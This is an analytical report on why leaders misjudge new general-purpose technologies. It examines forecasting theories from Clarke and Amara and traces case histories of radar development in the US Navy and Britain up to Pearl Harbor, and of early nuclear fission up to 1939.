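# Why Senior Leaders Misjudge New General-Purpose Technologies

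## What counts as misjudging a technology

Ministers, generals and company heads often have to decide what to do about a technology before anyone can show them what it will become, and some of those decisions have gone badly wrong. On 3 December 1945 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had led the American scientific war effort, told a Senate committee that a rocket able to carry an atomic bomb 3,000 miles would be impossible for many years. "I think we can leave that out of our thinking," he said. According to a 1962 essay by the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, reprinted in the Fabius Maximus blog post *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017), the Pentagon all but abandoned long-range rockets for nearly five years. The Soviet Union built one and used it in 1957 to put Sputnik, the first satellite, into orbit.

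Bush's damaging mistake was his advice to stop thinking about intercontinental missiles. He was right when he told the senators that nobody in 1945 knew how to build one, and the twelve years it took were arguably "many". But the size of the problem could already be estimated. Clarke calculates that a rocket able to carry the five-ton atomic bomb between continents would weigh about 200 tons, compared with 14 for the German V-2, and anyone who knew the bomb's weight could have done the same arithmetic.

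A leader here is someone who can commit money, people and policy, as Bush could, which excludes advisers and forecasters without that power. Bush underestimated a technology, judging it less near and less consequential than it proved to be. Overestimation is the opposite error. When a leader acts on the judgement, underestimation tends to lead to a miss (no action on a development that mattered) and overestimation to a false alarm (action on one that did not).

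### General-purpose technologies

Misjudging a technology matters most when the technology ends up nearly everywhere. In *General-Purpose Technologies*, the economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995) argued that whole eras of growth seem to rest on a few such technologies, including the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors. A general-purpose technology in their sense has three properties. It is pervasive, which Jovanovic and Rousseau, in a later comparison of electricity with information technology, take to mean that it spreads to most sectors. It keeps improving, so its users' costs keep falling. It also has what Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call innovational complementarities, meaning that it prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it, and much of its value depends on those inventions. Electric motors, for instance, transformed factories only after toolmakers had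 improved their machines so that each could run on its own motor.

That last property makes early judgement difficult. A leader looking at the first electric motor or the first computer sees a device whose main benefits depend on things that other people have yet to invent.

Computing and the internet fit the definition. *Engines of power*, by the political scientists Ding and Dafoe, points out that in armed forces alone the computer kept improving, forced changes of structure and found uses in targeting, logistics and code-breaking. The internet started as a narrow technical capability and became infrastructure for shops, banks, newspapers and telephone companies. Radar and nuclear fission fit only in part. Ding and Dafoe class nuclear weapons as a relatively narrow technology, and they exclude even aircraft, which improve continually and combine well with other inventions but have too limited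 a range of uses. As a rule of thumb, they look for a word like "computerisation", which aircraft engines lack. Radar has no such word either. It improved fast and led to other inventions, but most of its uses involve detecting and locating things, while fission's are mainly bombs, power stations and radioactive materials. This report includes both alongside computing and the internet because leaders had to judge them early, often in secret and with a war coming or under way.

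### Five questions inside one judgement

To ask whether a leader grasped a technology's "significance" is to run together at least five questions:

1. Can anyone make it work?
2. When will it work?
3. What will people use it for?
4. Who will have it first?
5. What will it change?

Leaders faced all five questions in each of the four cases, and answering one well does not guarantee answering the next well. The English mathematician Charles Babbage was right about the first question and wrong about the second. In the early nineteenth century he worked out how a machine could carry out any calculation in steps, and the British government gave him £17,000, a very large sum at the time, towards building one, but he never finished it. According to Clarke, the machine shops of the day could not cut gears precisely enough. Electronic computers arrived about a century later.

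The astronomer Simon Newcomb got the first question wrong and then, after the Wright brothers had flown, the third. He had argued in an essay that no combination of known materials and forces could carry a man long distances through the air. When he learned of the Wrights' success, he conceded that flying machines might be marginally possible, but thought them of no practical importance because he was sure they could never lift a passenger as well as a pilot. Designers also misjudge how their products will be used. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026), an economics column, describes VideaHealth, whose software finds cavities in dental X-rays. Dentists did not mind the help, but the coloured overlay won them over because they could show it to patients who were reluctant to have a tooth filled.

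On the fourth question, being first with a technology can matter less than being able to use it widely. Ding and Dafoe note that Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak to exploit electricity across its forces as Britain did. By their calculation, Russia's electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Russia did keep pace with Britain in submarines, a narrower technology. A minister who asked only which countries had electrical technology would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which would gain from it.

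The fifth question is the hardest, and for general-purpose technologies it may have no good early answer. Ding and Dafoe think the effects of such a technology on warfare are barely foreseeable because they come about through long chains of cause and effect. People can disagree even in hindsight. Half a century after the first commercial computers, Jovanovic and Rousseau found the age of information technology broadly similar to the age of electricity, while the economist Robert Gordon argued that it fell short.

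### Wrong, and unreasonable

A sensible judgement can prove wrong, and a poorly supported one can prove right. In the thirteenth century, the friar Roger Bacon wrote of flying machines and of great ships that one man could steer at speed. Clarke observes in a companion chapter, reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), that everything in the passage came true, but Bacon was relying more on faith than on logic.

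A fair test of a leader's judgement is based only on the circumstances when it was made. The relevant questions are what the leader knew or could have learned from an afternoon in a library, what competent people had by then concluded from the same facts, and whether the leader's stated confidence matched the evidence.

The Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell does badly on this test. In January 1941 he published a calculation that a rocket would need to weigh a million tons at take-off for every pound it carried to the Moon and back. Clarke puts the true figure, for the fuels of about 1960, at roughly one ton. Campbell's mathematics was sound, but he assumed a wasteful path and an acceleration so gentle that the rocket would burn most of its fuel at low altitude, working against gravity. The American rocket pioneer Robert Goddard had published better results years before, through the Smithsonian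 Institution.

William Pickering, another astronomer, misjudged the aeroplane less badly than his reputation suggests. A few years after the first flights, he reasoned that the power an aeroplane needs rises with the cube of its speed. If 30 horsepower gives 40 miles an hour, then 100 miles an hour needs 30 × (100/40)³, or about 470 horsepower. He concluded that "with our present devices" aircraft could not race trains or cars. This was reasonable as a statement about the devices of the day but failed as a forecast. By Pickering's death in 1938, aeroplanes were flying at 400 miles an hour, for which his rule gives 30,000 horsepower, far more than any aircraft of the time had. Designers had increased the power available and also reduced the power needed to fly at a given speed, which his calculation treated as fixed.

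Hindsight bias makes this test hard to apply, because people who know an outcome tend to think it was more predictable than it was. The bias also affects what they remember of their own opinions. Clarke complained that people who had called space flight impossible were quick to claim they had always said it could be done. He was exposed to the bias himself, and admitted to enjoying a chance to say "I told you so". The best protection is to read what people wrote at the time, including those on the losing side of the argument. Around the collapse of Napster, the early music-sharing service, record revenues were falling and lawsuits filled the news. Digitopoly's column grants that an observer could then have reasonably concluded that digital music's importance had been exaggerated. Streaming later reorganised the whole industry, but that does not make the conclusion unreasonable at the time.

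Famous blunders are also poor evidence because some of the quotations are doubtful or fake. In *You can quote them*, the quotation scholar Shapiro treats the "Spectacularly Wrong Prediction" as a celebrated category. A well-known example is the recording executive who turned down the Beatles in 1962, but Shapiro says only that he "allegedly" did so because guitar music was on its way out. Gizmodo's *7 famous quotes about the future that are actually fake* includes a remark about technology and a generation of idiots that, as far as anyone can find, Einstein never made.

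Checking each quotation solves only part of the problem, because nobody collects the dismissals that proved correct. Suppose a ministry turns away a hundred inventors, and ninety-five of the inventions come to nothing. An anthology of dismissals will include only the other five, so the ministry will appear to have been wrong every time. Readers cannot judge from the anthology whether the ministry was too sceptical, because that depends on what the five inventions were worth and what backing all hundred would have cost.

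The same refusal can be both a misjudgment and a sound decision. In 1842 the Chancellor of the Exchequer asked George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, to evaluate Babbage's Analytical Engine, and Airy called it "worthless". The editor of Fabius Maximus ranks the refusal among humanity's largest missed opportunities. Clarke, in the chapter on the same page, thinks Babbage was born a hundred years too soon. If Clarke is right, the Chancellor was right not to fund the engine, even though Airy was wrong about what such machines would eventually change.

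### What would make the errors systematic

Either of two findings would show that leaders misjudge technologies. The first is a consistent error in one direction. For dates, this can be measured by subtracting the year a technology arrived from the year a leader expected it, then averaging over many technologies. An average well above zero means that leaders expect technologies too late, and one well below zero means that they expect them too soon. But a technology that never arrives has no date to subtract, so the average leaves out the worst overestimates. Only large sets of recorded forecasts, including those for technologies that never arrived, can settle whether leaders err in one direction.

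The other finding is a recurring cause. Errors might average out to zero and still follow a rule, for example if a technology's inventors were regularly too hopeful and the officials they approached too doubtful. Four cases are too few to establish that errors tend in one direction, but they can show that a particular cause contributed to them. If the same cause turned up in air defence, nuclear physics, office machinery and telecommunications, coincidence would be a weak explanation.

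### Two early hypotheses

Clarke offered a theory of why predictions fail. According to his 1999 foreword, transcribed in *Quotes* (Arsov, 2025), the theory began in a series of essays for *Playboy* in 1961, which became the book *Profiles of the Future* the next year. Clarke sorted bad predictions into two classes. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot see the conclusion they point to. In a failure of imagination, the forecaster handles the known facts correctly, but the vital ones are still undiscovered and he does not admit that they might exist. Clarke thought failures of nerve were more common and failures of imagination less blameworthy. His standard example of a failure of imagination is the French philosopher Auguste Comte, who declared in 1835 that nobody could ever know what the stars are made of. The spectroscope later made this possible by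 revealing chemical composition from light. Clarke also put the physicist Ernest Rutherford's mockery of atomic energy in this class.

Dates can separate the two classes by showing whether the decisive fact was available when the leader spoke, which makes the theory testable. Clarke's own examples fit the classes less neatly than he supposed. Newcomb did not understand aerodynamics and Campbell had not read Goddard, so both look more like cases of ignorance than of cowardice. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, told the House of Lords in May 1945 that a very long-range rocket would be more than 90 per cent fuel, with a negligible payload. Clarke groups him with the failures of nerve, while allowing that his conclusion was true that spring and false by the summer, when the atomic bomb made a small payload worth sending. People outside the secret did not know about the bomb when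 Cherwell spoke.

Clarke's catalogue is also weak evidence about leaders, since most of the people in it were astronomers and professors with no budget to commit. He collected dismissals, so overestimates would hardly appear, and the catalogue is poor support for his claim that too much imagination is much rarer than too little. He advises following every technical extrapolation to its logical end, because he holds that whatever is possible in theory will happen if people want it badly enough. No failure could refute that, because one can always reply that people didn't want the thing enough. A leader who took the advice literally would risk many false alarms.

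The second hypothesis, Amara's law, holds that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Boing Boing's obituary, *Roy Amara, forecaster, RIP* (2008), credits the saying to Roy Amara, an engineer and for many years president of the Institute for the Future, a Californian forecasting group. There is little written evidence of its origin. *Amara's law*, a mailing-list message by Atkins (2001), passes on a correction from a member of the institute's staff that the saying was Amara's and not the forecaster Paul Saffo's, though Amara's colleagues disagreed about the exact words. When the columnist Ridley looked into the date in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, colleagues could suggest only the 1960s or 1970s.

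A saying similar to Amara's was in print by 1965. In a footnote to *Libraries of the Future*, the computer scientist Licklider quotes "a modern maxim" that people overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be done in five or ten. He had just underestimated progress himself. His text gave the capacity of the largest fast computer memory as nearly ten million bits and supposed that it might double every two years. Shortly after he wrote this, manufacturers announced memories of up to 72 million bits per computer for delivery in 1966, an increase that would have taken almost six years at his assumed rate. Amara may well have coined the version about effects, but the underlying idea was circulating before the earliest evidence that he expressed it.

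Digitopoly's column argues that people expect too much of a new technology at first and too little later because they look at the technology and ignore the economy around it. New products disappoint early because they run into purchasing rules, old equipment, training and staff with settled routines, none of which the designers met in the laboratory. This disappointment can show up in national statistics as a productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity stalls or dips before it rises. Later the obstacles ease, and thousands of firms copy one another's successes and build on them in combinations that no single planner could have foreseen.

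Clarke and Amara mostly answer different questions, so both could be right, even though Clarke's sceptics underestimated technologies from the start and, under Amara's law, people overestimate them at first. Clarke's examples concern whether a technology can work and how soon, and the people who were wrong were largely outsiders to the field. Amara's law concerns what a technology changes once it exists, and Digitopoly's column attributes the error to the technologists themselves. A leader who heard only from sceptical outsiders and hopeful inventors would have trouble with all five questions.

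Amara's law is almost impossible to refute, however, because it does not specify how long the short run lasts. Bush's twelve years count as the long run under the maxim that Licklider printed, so his underestimate confirms the law. But electricity took many decades to spread through the armed forces, and on that timescale twelve years is the short run, so the same underestimate counts against the law.

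## Radar, 1904 to 1941

Radar detects distant objects, such as ships and aircraft, by picking up the radio waves they reflect. The simplest early method used a continuous wave and a receiver some distance from the transmitter, which picked up both the direct wave and the reflected one. As the target moved, the two waves alternately reinforced and weakened each other, making the signal flutter. The flutter showed that a target was present but not how far away it was. The method failed if the receiver was close to the transmitter, because the direct wave drowned out the echo. Boslaugh notes in *Birth of Radio Location in the United States Navy* that American experimenters had to separate the transmitter and receiver by more than the length of even a large ship, which made the method nearly useless at sea.

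Pulses solved both problems. The transmitter sends a burst lasting a few millionths of a second, then stops while the receiver times the echo. Radio waves cover 300 metres in a microsecond, so an echo that returns after 100 microseconds has travelled 30 kilometres, to a target 15 kilometres away and back. But the echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance, so doubling the range requires a transmitter sixteen times as strong.

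### Hülsmeyer's ship detector

Christian Hülsmeyer, a 22-year-old technician from Düsseldorf, applied for a patent on 30 April 1904 for a radio ship detector intended to prevent collisions in fog. His Telemobiloskop had a spark transmitter and a receiver side by side, screened from each other so that only a wave reflected from a metal object would set off an alarm. In *Christian Hülsmeyer and about the early days of radar inventions*, Bauer (2005) reconstructs the response to the device from Dutch shipping archives and finds it was less of a flat rejection than the legend suggests.

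In May Hülsmeyer showed the device in the courtyard of a Cologne hotel, where it responded to a metal gate about ten metres away. On 9 June the head of the Holland-America Line, J. V. Wierdsma, let him try it on a harbour tender at Rotterdam in front of technical experts from the big Atlantic shipping lines. It went off whenever a vessel passed. In their minutes, the experts called the apparatus unfinished and the trial very limited, but accepted that the principle was correct. When Hülsmeyer's business partner announced a larger set in September, Wierdsma offered the tender again and promised that if the trial succeeded he would install the device on a bigger ship, perhaps a liner for a round trip to New York.

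The second trial, off the Hook of Holland, failed. At the shipping lines' next conference, in June 1905, one delegate reported that the principle itself had "been proved to be an error". The German radio company Telefunken returned the patent papers that August, saying it had no use for the invention. Hülsmeyer dissolved his company in October.

Sources still disagree about what Hülsmeyer's device could do, so it is unclear whether those who refused it were wrong. *History Update* gives the usual account, in which it rang a bell for ships up to 5 kilometres away. Colin (2004), in *Radar Innovation and Proofs from C.Hülsmeyer*, finds that the known tests show only the detection of metal plates at very short range. A contributor to a discussion at IEEE Milestones, which commemorates engineering achievements, replies that the set in a Munich museum still works and reaches about 3 kilometres.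 Even if the longer ranges are right, the device had serious faults. The version Hülsmeyer demonstrated could not measure distance, although he later patented a way to do it. He also used untuned circuits, which Telefunken was already calling inferior, so his receiver would respond to almost any radio signal. Bauer suspects that coastal wireless stations, or the transmitter's own reflections from the ship's structure, ruined the trial at the Hook.

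The shipping lines also had an alternative that worked. Lightships could lower a bell into the water, and a steamer with underwater microphones could hear it more than ten miles away and, by some accounts, take its bearing to within a degree and a half. The Holland-America Line leased this equipment, at 3,360 marks a year for one liner, and used the system for decades. It could not detect a ship without a bell, so it did only part of what Hülsmeyer intended his device to do. Still, a shipping manager in 1905 had good reason to choose the bells over the Telemobiloskop.

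The delegate who declared the principle an error had no such excuse, because the physicist Heinrich Hertz had shown in the 1880s that metal reflects radio waves, and the lines' own experts had watched it happen at Rotterdam. One failed trial was evidence about the crude receiver used, but treating it as evidence about the principle gave everyone a reason not to look again when better parts appeared. According to NavWeaps' *German Naval Radar*, the German Navy turned down another radio-echo proposal in 1916 as unimportant to the war effort. The Holland-America Line cancelled its last bell contracts on 18 December 1934, within days of the first test in which American engineers bounced radar pulses off an aircraft.

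### The US Navy takes fourteen years

Those engineers worked at the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington, and two of them had come across radio detection twelve years earlier. According to *New Eye for the Navy* (Allison, 1981), the laboratory's official history of the project, Albert Hoyt Taylor and Leo Young were testing a high-frequency radio link across the Potomac in September 1922 when a wooden steamer, the *Dorchester*, made the signal fade in and out. Within days, Taylor wrote to the Navy's Bureau of Engineering. He suggested that destroyers stationed miles apart might detect an enemy ship passing between them in fog, darkness or smoke, but admitted he could not say whether the idea was practical.

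The bureau never answered, and no record of its discussions survives. The only explanation came years later from Stanford Hooper, who headed its radio division at the time. Hooper said that he and his colleagues had thought the system impractical for ships or aircraft because they had no tube that could generate short enough waves, and that they had little money and more urgent projects. Taylor came to think the decision shortsighted. Allison is more forgiving, arguing that high-frequency radio was immature in 1922 and that a clumsy early device might have put the Navy off a better one later. Taylor and Young did not press the matter, which Allison takes as a sign that they didn't give it high priority either.

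The 1930 refusal is harder to defend. That June, Young and a colleague, Lawrence Hyland, noticed that aircraft flying overhead disturbed their radio beams. After months of spare-time experiments, Taylor sent the bureau an eleven-page letter, dated 5 November, with diagrams and results. The bureau replied without enthusiasm. It did not formally authorise work on detecting enemy ships and aircraft by radio until the laboratory's acting director added his own letter in January 1931. It then ordered strict secrecy and supplied no money or staff.

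The project then had to compete with engineers' other work for their time. In late 1931 the laboratory's director, Captain Edgar Oberlin, complained that he could get no support for a project shown to be feasible a year earlier, while the bureau took up discoveries in communications at once. He blamed the bureau's immediate financial interests. The Depression and naval treaties had left the bureau short of money, but Hooper also objected to the laboratory on principle. He thought commercial companies should do the Navy's research, and when an admiral asked him at a hearing whether he believed in a research laboratory, he answered, "Not a research laboratory for the Navy." Hooper had already helped arrange the laboratory's transfer to the bureau. Oberlin fought the transfer before the Navy's senior advisory board and then, through allies, before Congress. Both were sympathetic, but he lost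 his post. Over the next few years the number of routine test jobs in the radio and sound divisions rose from 10 to 68, while the number of staff stayed about the same.

Under special conditions, the engineers had detected aircraft nearly 50 miles from the transmitter by July 1932. But their continuous-wave method placed the transmitter and receiver far apart, so a fleet could not use it. Some of the delay therefore reflects a real technical obstacle. Taylor saw that the method might suit the Army, which defended fixed places. *NRL History* (Parry, 2010), an article by the laboratory's own press office, describes a December 1930 demonstration for Army officers at which the head of the Signal Corps laboratories argued that the technique did little to locate an aircraft precisely. He was right about the equipment he was shown. The Army started its own project in 1932, partly at the Navy's suggestion.

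In early 1934 Young persuaded a doubtful Taylor to try pulses, and the job went to a young engineer, Robert Page. That December Page picked up echoes from a small aircraft flying along the Potomac, but only when it was so close that anyone could already have seen or heard it. He then needed a new receiver. By then the bureau gave the work so little support that he charged the receiver's design to a communications project, and the workshop left the receiver half built for two months.

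Early in 1935 Taylor and the head of the sound division called on James Scrugham, an engineer by training who sat on the House subcommittee for naval spending, and a few days later they had another $100,000 from Congress for long-term research. Parry dates the grant to 1934 and says it was for radar, but Allison's records show a general increase, which the laboratory planned to spread over fifteen studies, with radio detection ninth on its list. In the summer of 1935 the bureau moved radio detection up to third. Allison guesses that this was due to Harold Bowen, who had just become the bureau's chief and apparently rated radar more highly than the laboratory did.

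The money paid for a full-time assistant for Page, and Taylor gave the pair six months to produce results. On 28 April 1936 they saw clean echoes from aircraft two and a half miles away, and by 6 May the range was 17 miles. According to Allison, a commander and a lieutenant from the bureau came on 10 June, and two days later Bowen signed a letter giving the work "the highest possible priority". The admirals came after that, although in the usual account, which Parry repeats, a party of them watched in June and then granted the project top priority.

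After that, the senior officers were in more of a hurry than the engineers. The commander of the US Fleet asked for an early trial at sea. Page thought it premature, and the results aboard the destroyer *Leary* in 1937 were disappointing. In January 1939 a better set on the battleship *New York* tracked aircraft out to 48 miles, and Boslaugh quotes the captain's advice to fit one to every aircraft carrier at once. The Navy ordered its first six production sets that October. Boslaugh argues that senior officers, despite their reputation for resisting new equipment, saw radar's value early, and the record from 1936 onwards supports him. The bureau was mostly responsible for the earlier delay. Hooper later admitted that he and his colleagues had not seen radar's importance in its early stages or supported it strongly.

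### Britain asks for a death ray

British officials began with the problem of air defence, before they had any device in mind. In a 1934 exercise, well over half the bombers sent against London reached their targets unopposed, although the defenders knew the routes in advance. The Army was trying to hear aircraft with giant concrete sound mirrors. According to Purbeck Radar, a museum trust, a passing milk cart ruined a demonstration of the mirrors for Air Marshal Hugh Dowding, who controlled the Air Ministry's research money. A. P. Rowe, an assistant in the ministry's scientific directorate, then read all its files on air defence and warned in writing that Britain would lose a major war unless somebody found something new. In November his superior, H. E. Wimperis, took a proposal to the Secretary of State for Air, who agreed to set up a committee under the scientist Henry Tizard.

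Wimperis also asked Robert Watson-Watt, head of a government radio research station, whether radio waves could disable an aircraft or its pilot. Watson-Watt gave the sums to his colleague Arnold Wilkins, who found the death ray hopeless. By a rough modern calculation, raising the temperature of a 70-kilogram man by four degrees in ten minutes takes about 1.6 kilowatts. If he is five kilometres away and exposes a square metre to the radio waves, a transmitter radiating equally in all directions would need some 500 billion watts to deliver that much power to him. An aerial that concentrated the beam a hundredfold would reduce this to 5 billion watts, but the BBC's powerful short-wave station at Daventry radiated only 10,000.

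Detection needs far less power, because a sensitive receiver only has to pick up the reflected wave. Wilkins pointed this out, and Watson-Watt's reply to the ministry mentioned the "still difficult, but less unpromising problem of radio detection". The Tizard Committee heard this at its first meeting, on 28 January 1935, and asked for figures. UKSSDC's *1935* dates Watson-Watt's memorandum to 12 February and describes the proposal as combining existing research on timing echoes from the upper atmosphere and on finding the direction of thunderstorms.

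Wimperis asked Dowding for £10,000. Dowding was interested, but he refused to commit scarce money based only on a calculation and wanted a practical test first. The test took place two weeks after the date of the memorandum. Bournemouth University's *The Daventry Demonstration* describes how Wilkins put a receiver and an oscilloscope in a van near the BBC station, which was already transmitting a suitable beam. A Heyford bomber then flew back and forth at heights between 6,000 and 1,000 feet. The screen showed the aircraft at up to eight miles, and Dowding released the money.

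The Daventry trial used a continuous wave and a separate receiver. American engineers had been detecting aircraft in much the same way since 1930, and Page had seen his first pulse echoes two months before the trial. The US Navy had more evidence in its files that radar could work than Dowding had when he funded it. But in Britain, the people who needed radar, those who had proposed it and those who could fund it were all waiting for the result of the same test.

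Progress was then quick. By July 1935 the team on the Suffolk coast was detecting aircraft at 40 miles. Watson-Watt proposed a chain of coastal stations, the government authorised the first five, and the one at Bawdsey was working by August 1936, eighteen months after his memorandum. That year, long before the chain was complete, Tizard got the Royal Air Force to practise directing fighters from the ground at Biggin Hill. Stations were to telephone their plots to an operations room, which would combine them with sightings from ground observers. The Biggin Hill trials convinced Tizard that the system would work against massed raids by day but fail against scattered raiders at night, so he pressed for radar small enough to fit in a fighter. In the autumn of 1937 an experimental airborne set detected other aircraft.

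### Tizard and Lindemann

The committee is also known for a quarrel between Tizard and Frederick Lindemann, later Lord Cherwell, an Oxford physicist who joined it in mid-1935. Lindemann was a friend of Winston Churchill and later advised him on atomic policy. *Science and Government* (1961), by the novelist and former government scientist C. P. Snow, made the story well known. In Snow's version, the committee chose radar, Lindemann fought to put infra-red detection and parachute mines ahead of it, and Britain was lucky that he lost.

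The dates alone weaken this account. Dowding had paid for the first radar work months before Lindemann joined, and the break came in mid-1936, when the Bawdsey station was nearly ready. Lindemann could have disturbed radar's priority, but he played no part in its adoption.

In a letter to Lindemann that summer (*Lindemann clashes with the Air Defence Research Committee*), Tizard, Lindemann's chairman, angrily complained that Churchill had used Lindemann's criticisms to attack the committee in writing without first asking for Tizard's views. Tizard did not mind Lindemann discussing the work with Churchill if it produced new ideas. If it produced only ill-founded criticism, he wrote, "the only effect of your actions is to retard progress". Tizard did not accuse Lindemann of opposing radar in the letter, but he promised a statement on the priority given to different items of work, so Snow had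 reason to say that they disagreed about priorities.

Historians have since shifted the emphasis from radar to Lindemann's conduct. *Gentlemanly professionals within the Civil Service* (Chaston, 1997) traces the rift to his unwillingness to follow the professional practices that the other members expected. Watson-Watt's actions also don't fit Snow's account. He went to Churchill, through Lindemann, to complain that the Air Ministry was developing radar too slowly. Lindemann was then pressing for more radar, but in a way his colleagues found intolerable. Two members resigned, and the air minister re-formed the committee without Lindemann.

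### Why Britain moved faster

Fear of bombing, the most popular explanation for Britain's speed, is only a partial one. R. V. Jones, a physicist in wartime intelligence, favoured it in a foreword quoted by the Naval Historical Society of Australia. He wrote that German radar was in some respects technically better, but that the threat from the Luftwaffe had brought British officers and scientists into close partnership at every level, and that this did more than anything else to give Britain its lead in using radar. Fear explains why Rowe opened the files, but not why officials chose radar, since the same fear had produced the concrete mirrors and the question about a death ray. Nor does it explain the American turn of 1935 and 1936, which followed new funding, a new bureau chief and a working demonstration.

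Radar in Britain benefited more from a short path between the engineers and the man with the budget than from access to ministers. Wimperis could take a proposal straight to the Secretary of State, which saved time, but Lindemann used his access to a future prime minister to start a dispute. The American laboratory reported to the Assistant Secretary of the Navy until 1931, and Oberlin got a hearing from both the Navy's top advisory board and Congress, but the Bureau of Engineering controlled most of the money. Taylor had no similar path to funding until he called on Scrugham.

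There is better evidence that a cheap experiment can change leaders' minds. In both Britain and the United States, an inexpensive demonstration changed the decision within days. But American engineers had been running cheap experiments since 1922 without changing any decisions, and the Army officers who watched one in 1930 were unimpressed. The Daventry test was decisive because Dowding had said beforehand what he would pay for, and because detecting an aircraft a few miles away settled the point he doubted. A similar result could not have settled the US Navy's doubts, which included whether the equipment would ever fit on a ship.

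The most important difference between the two countries was probably what the RAF and the US Navy needed from radar. The RAF needed it to direct fighters, and bulky apparatus was good enough because it could put tall masts on a coast and connect them by telephone. The US Navy needed a single compact set that would survive gunfire. Some of its delay was therefore the time it took to solve a harder problem, and more enthusiasm in 1930 would not have removed that part. Still, if the Navy had wanted radar, it could have hired someone to work on the problem full time before 1935. The two countries differed in so many ways that comparing them cannot show how much each cause contributed.

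### Opana, 7 December 1941

By December 1941 the US Army had mobile radar sets around the Hawaiian island of Oahu. On 7 December two privates, Joseph Lockard and George Elliott, were running the one at Opana, near the island's northern tip. They were supposed to shut it down at seven, but they kept it on because the truck taking them to breakfast was late and Elliott wanted practice. At 7.02 an echo appeared more than 130 miles to the north, so large that Lockard at first suspected a fault in the set. It came from the first wave of Japanese aircraft on their way to Pearl Harbor.

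The men telephoned the information centre at Fort Shafter. Most of its staff had gone to breakfast, and the call reached Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, a fighter pilot on his second shift there who had almost no training for the job. Tyler knew that American B-17 bombers were due from California that morning, and he told Lockard not to worry. The first bombs fell a little before eight.

Tyler's guess was reasonable given what he knew. B-17s really were coming from roughly the same direction, and they arrived in the middle of the attack. Lockard had told him that the echo was the biggest he had ever seen, but not that it probably meant more than fifty aircraft, far more than any flight of bombers from California. Nobody at the centre could tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones, because the Navy and the bomber command had no officers there to identify their aircraft. The RAF had started to practise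 that part of the work at Biggin Hill in 1936, while its radar chain was still under construction. On Oahu the Army had working radar before it had a working information centre. The operators gave their warning more than half an hour before the attack, but Tyler did not pass it on.

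## Nuclear fission: the bomb and the power station

Nuclear fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, usually uranium, into two lighter ones. Each split releases about 200 million electron-volts of energy, while even a vigorous chemical reaction releases only a few electron-volts per molecule. Leaders had to judge fission without the kind of demonstration that had settled the argument over radar. Watson-Watt's team could detect one bomber and show an official the trace on a screen, but nobody could demonstrate a small atomic bomb, because the smallest quantity of material that will explode can wreck a city. Until the first test in July 1945, everyone who paid for the bomb was relying on calculations.

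### Rutherford's "moonshine"

By 1903 physicists knew that radioactive atoms held far more energy than any fuel, and they spent the next thirty years arguing about whether anyone could release it. Ernest Rutherford, head of the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge and the leading nuclear physicist of the day, gave the best-known answer at a British Association meeting in September 1933. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes him as saying that anyone who claimed people could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was "talking moonshine". Popular versions often drop the qualifying words, which limit the claim to the methods of 1933, much as "with our present devices" limited Pickering's claim about aeroplanes. But another account of the speech quotes Rutherford as adding, about commercial use, that "we are not likely ever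 to be able to do so".

He was right about the methods he had in mind. Physicists were splitting lithium nuclei by firing protons at them, and only about one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus. Each split released about 17 million electron-volts, but accelerating a hundred million protons to a million electron-volts each took about six million times as much energy. Einstein compared the technique to shooting in the dark at scarce birds. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, said in 1936 that practical atomic energy seemed to get more remote as knowledge advanced.

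Rutherford also hedged. Badash and colleagues report that around 1930 he told the secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence. In a 1936 lecture he said that slow neutrons, uncharged particles that enter a nucleus without being repelled, opened new possibilities if someone could find a way to make them in quantity using little energy. The "not likely ever" version supports Clarke's view that the remark was a failure of imagination, but the qualifying words and the 1936 lecture count against it.

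### Szilard's patent

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin that spring, read about the speech in London and was irritated. While walking the streets, he thought of a way around the problem. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could produce four, then eight, and the reaction would sustain itself without an accelerator. He took an early version of the chain-reaction idea, which used charged particles, to the Cavendish, and told a friend that he "was thrown out of Rutherford's office."

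In 1934 Szilard applied for a patent on the right general idea, a chain reaction carried by neutrons. He gave some thought to the size of the apparatus and how to draw off the heat, but he had no substance that would work, because nobody knew that uranium could split. His worked example passed a single neutron and a hypothetical double neutron back and forth between beryllium and carbon, so each reaction set off only one more. An early draft mentioned uranium and thorium as unstable elements, but he removed that claim. The Nuclear Weapon Archive credits the patent with the key concept of critical mass and calls Szilard the legally recognised inventor of the atomic bomb. This credit is generous, since no engineer could have built a bomb or a working reactor from the patent.

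Szilard wanted the patent kept secret, and warned British officials of explosives thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs. On 27 September 1935 he explained his ideas to the War Office's research department at Woolwich. Coombes (1935), writing for the Director of Artillery on 8 October, saw "no reason to keep the specification secret" as far as the War Department was concerned. The Admiralty accepted the patent in February 1936. Lindemann, Tizard's opponent on the air defence committee, had supported Szilard, arguing that secrecy would cost the government nothing even if the odds were a hundred to one against.

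The War Office's refusal was reasonable given what was in the patent, and so was Lindemann's argument for accepting it. Szilard's unfunded plan to test all 92 elements systematically is a better candidate for a missed opportunity. He wanted £2,000 for it, and Chaim Weizmann, the chemist and Zionist leader, tried to raise the money but failed. The search would have reached uranium, but it might still have missed fission, as Enrico Fermi's team in Rome did when it split uranium in 1934 without realising it.

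By the end of 1938 Szilard had given up as well. On 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. That same month in Berlin, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. A barium atom weighs a little over half as much as a uranium atom, and Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had split. On 26 January 1939 Szilard cabled London to say he wanted the patent after all. Estimating how often such foresight proves right takes a large collection of forecasts, so this one success is not enough.

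### From tons to a kilogram

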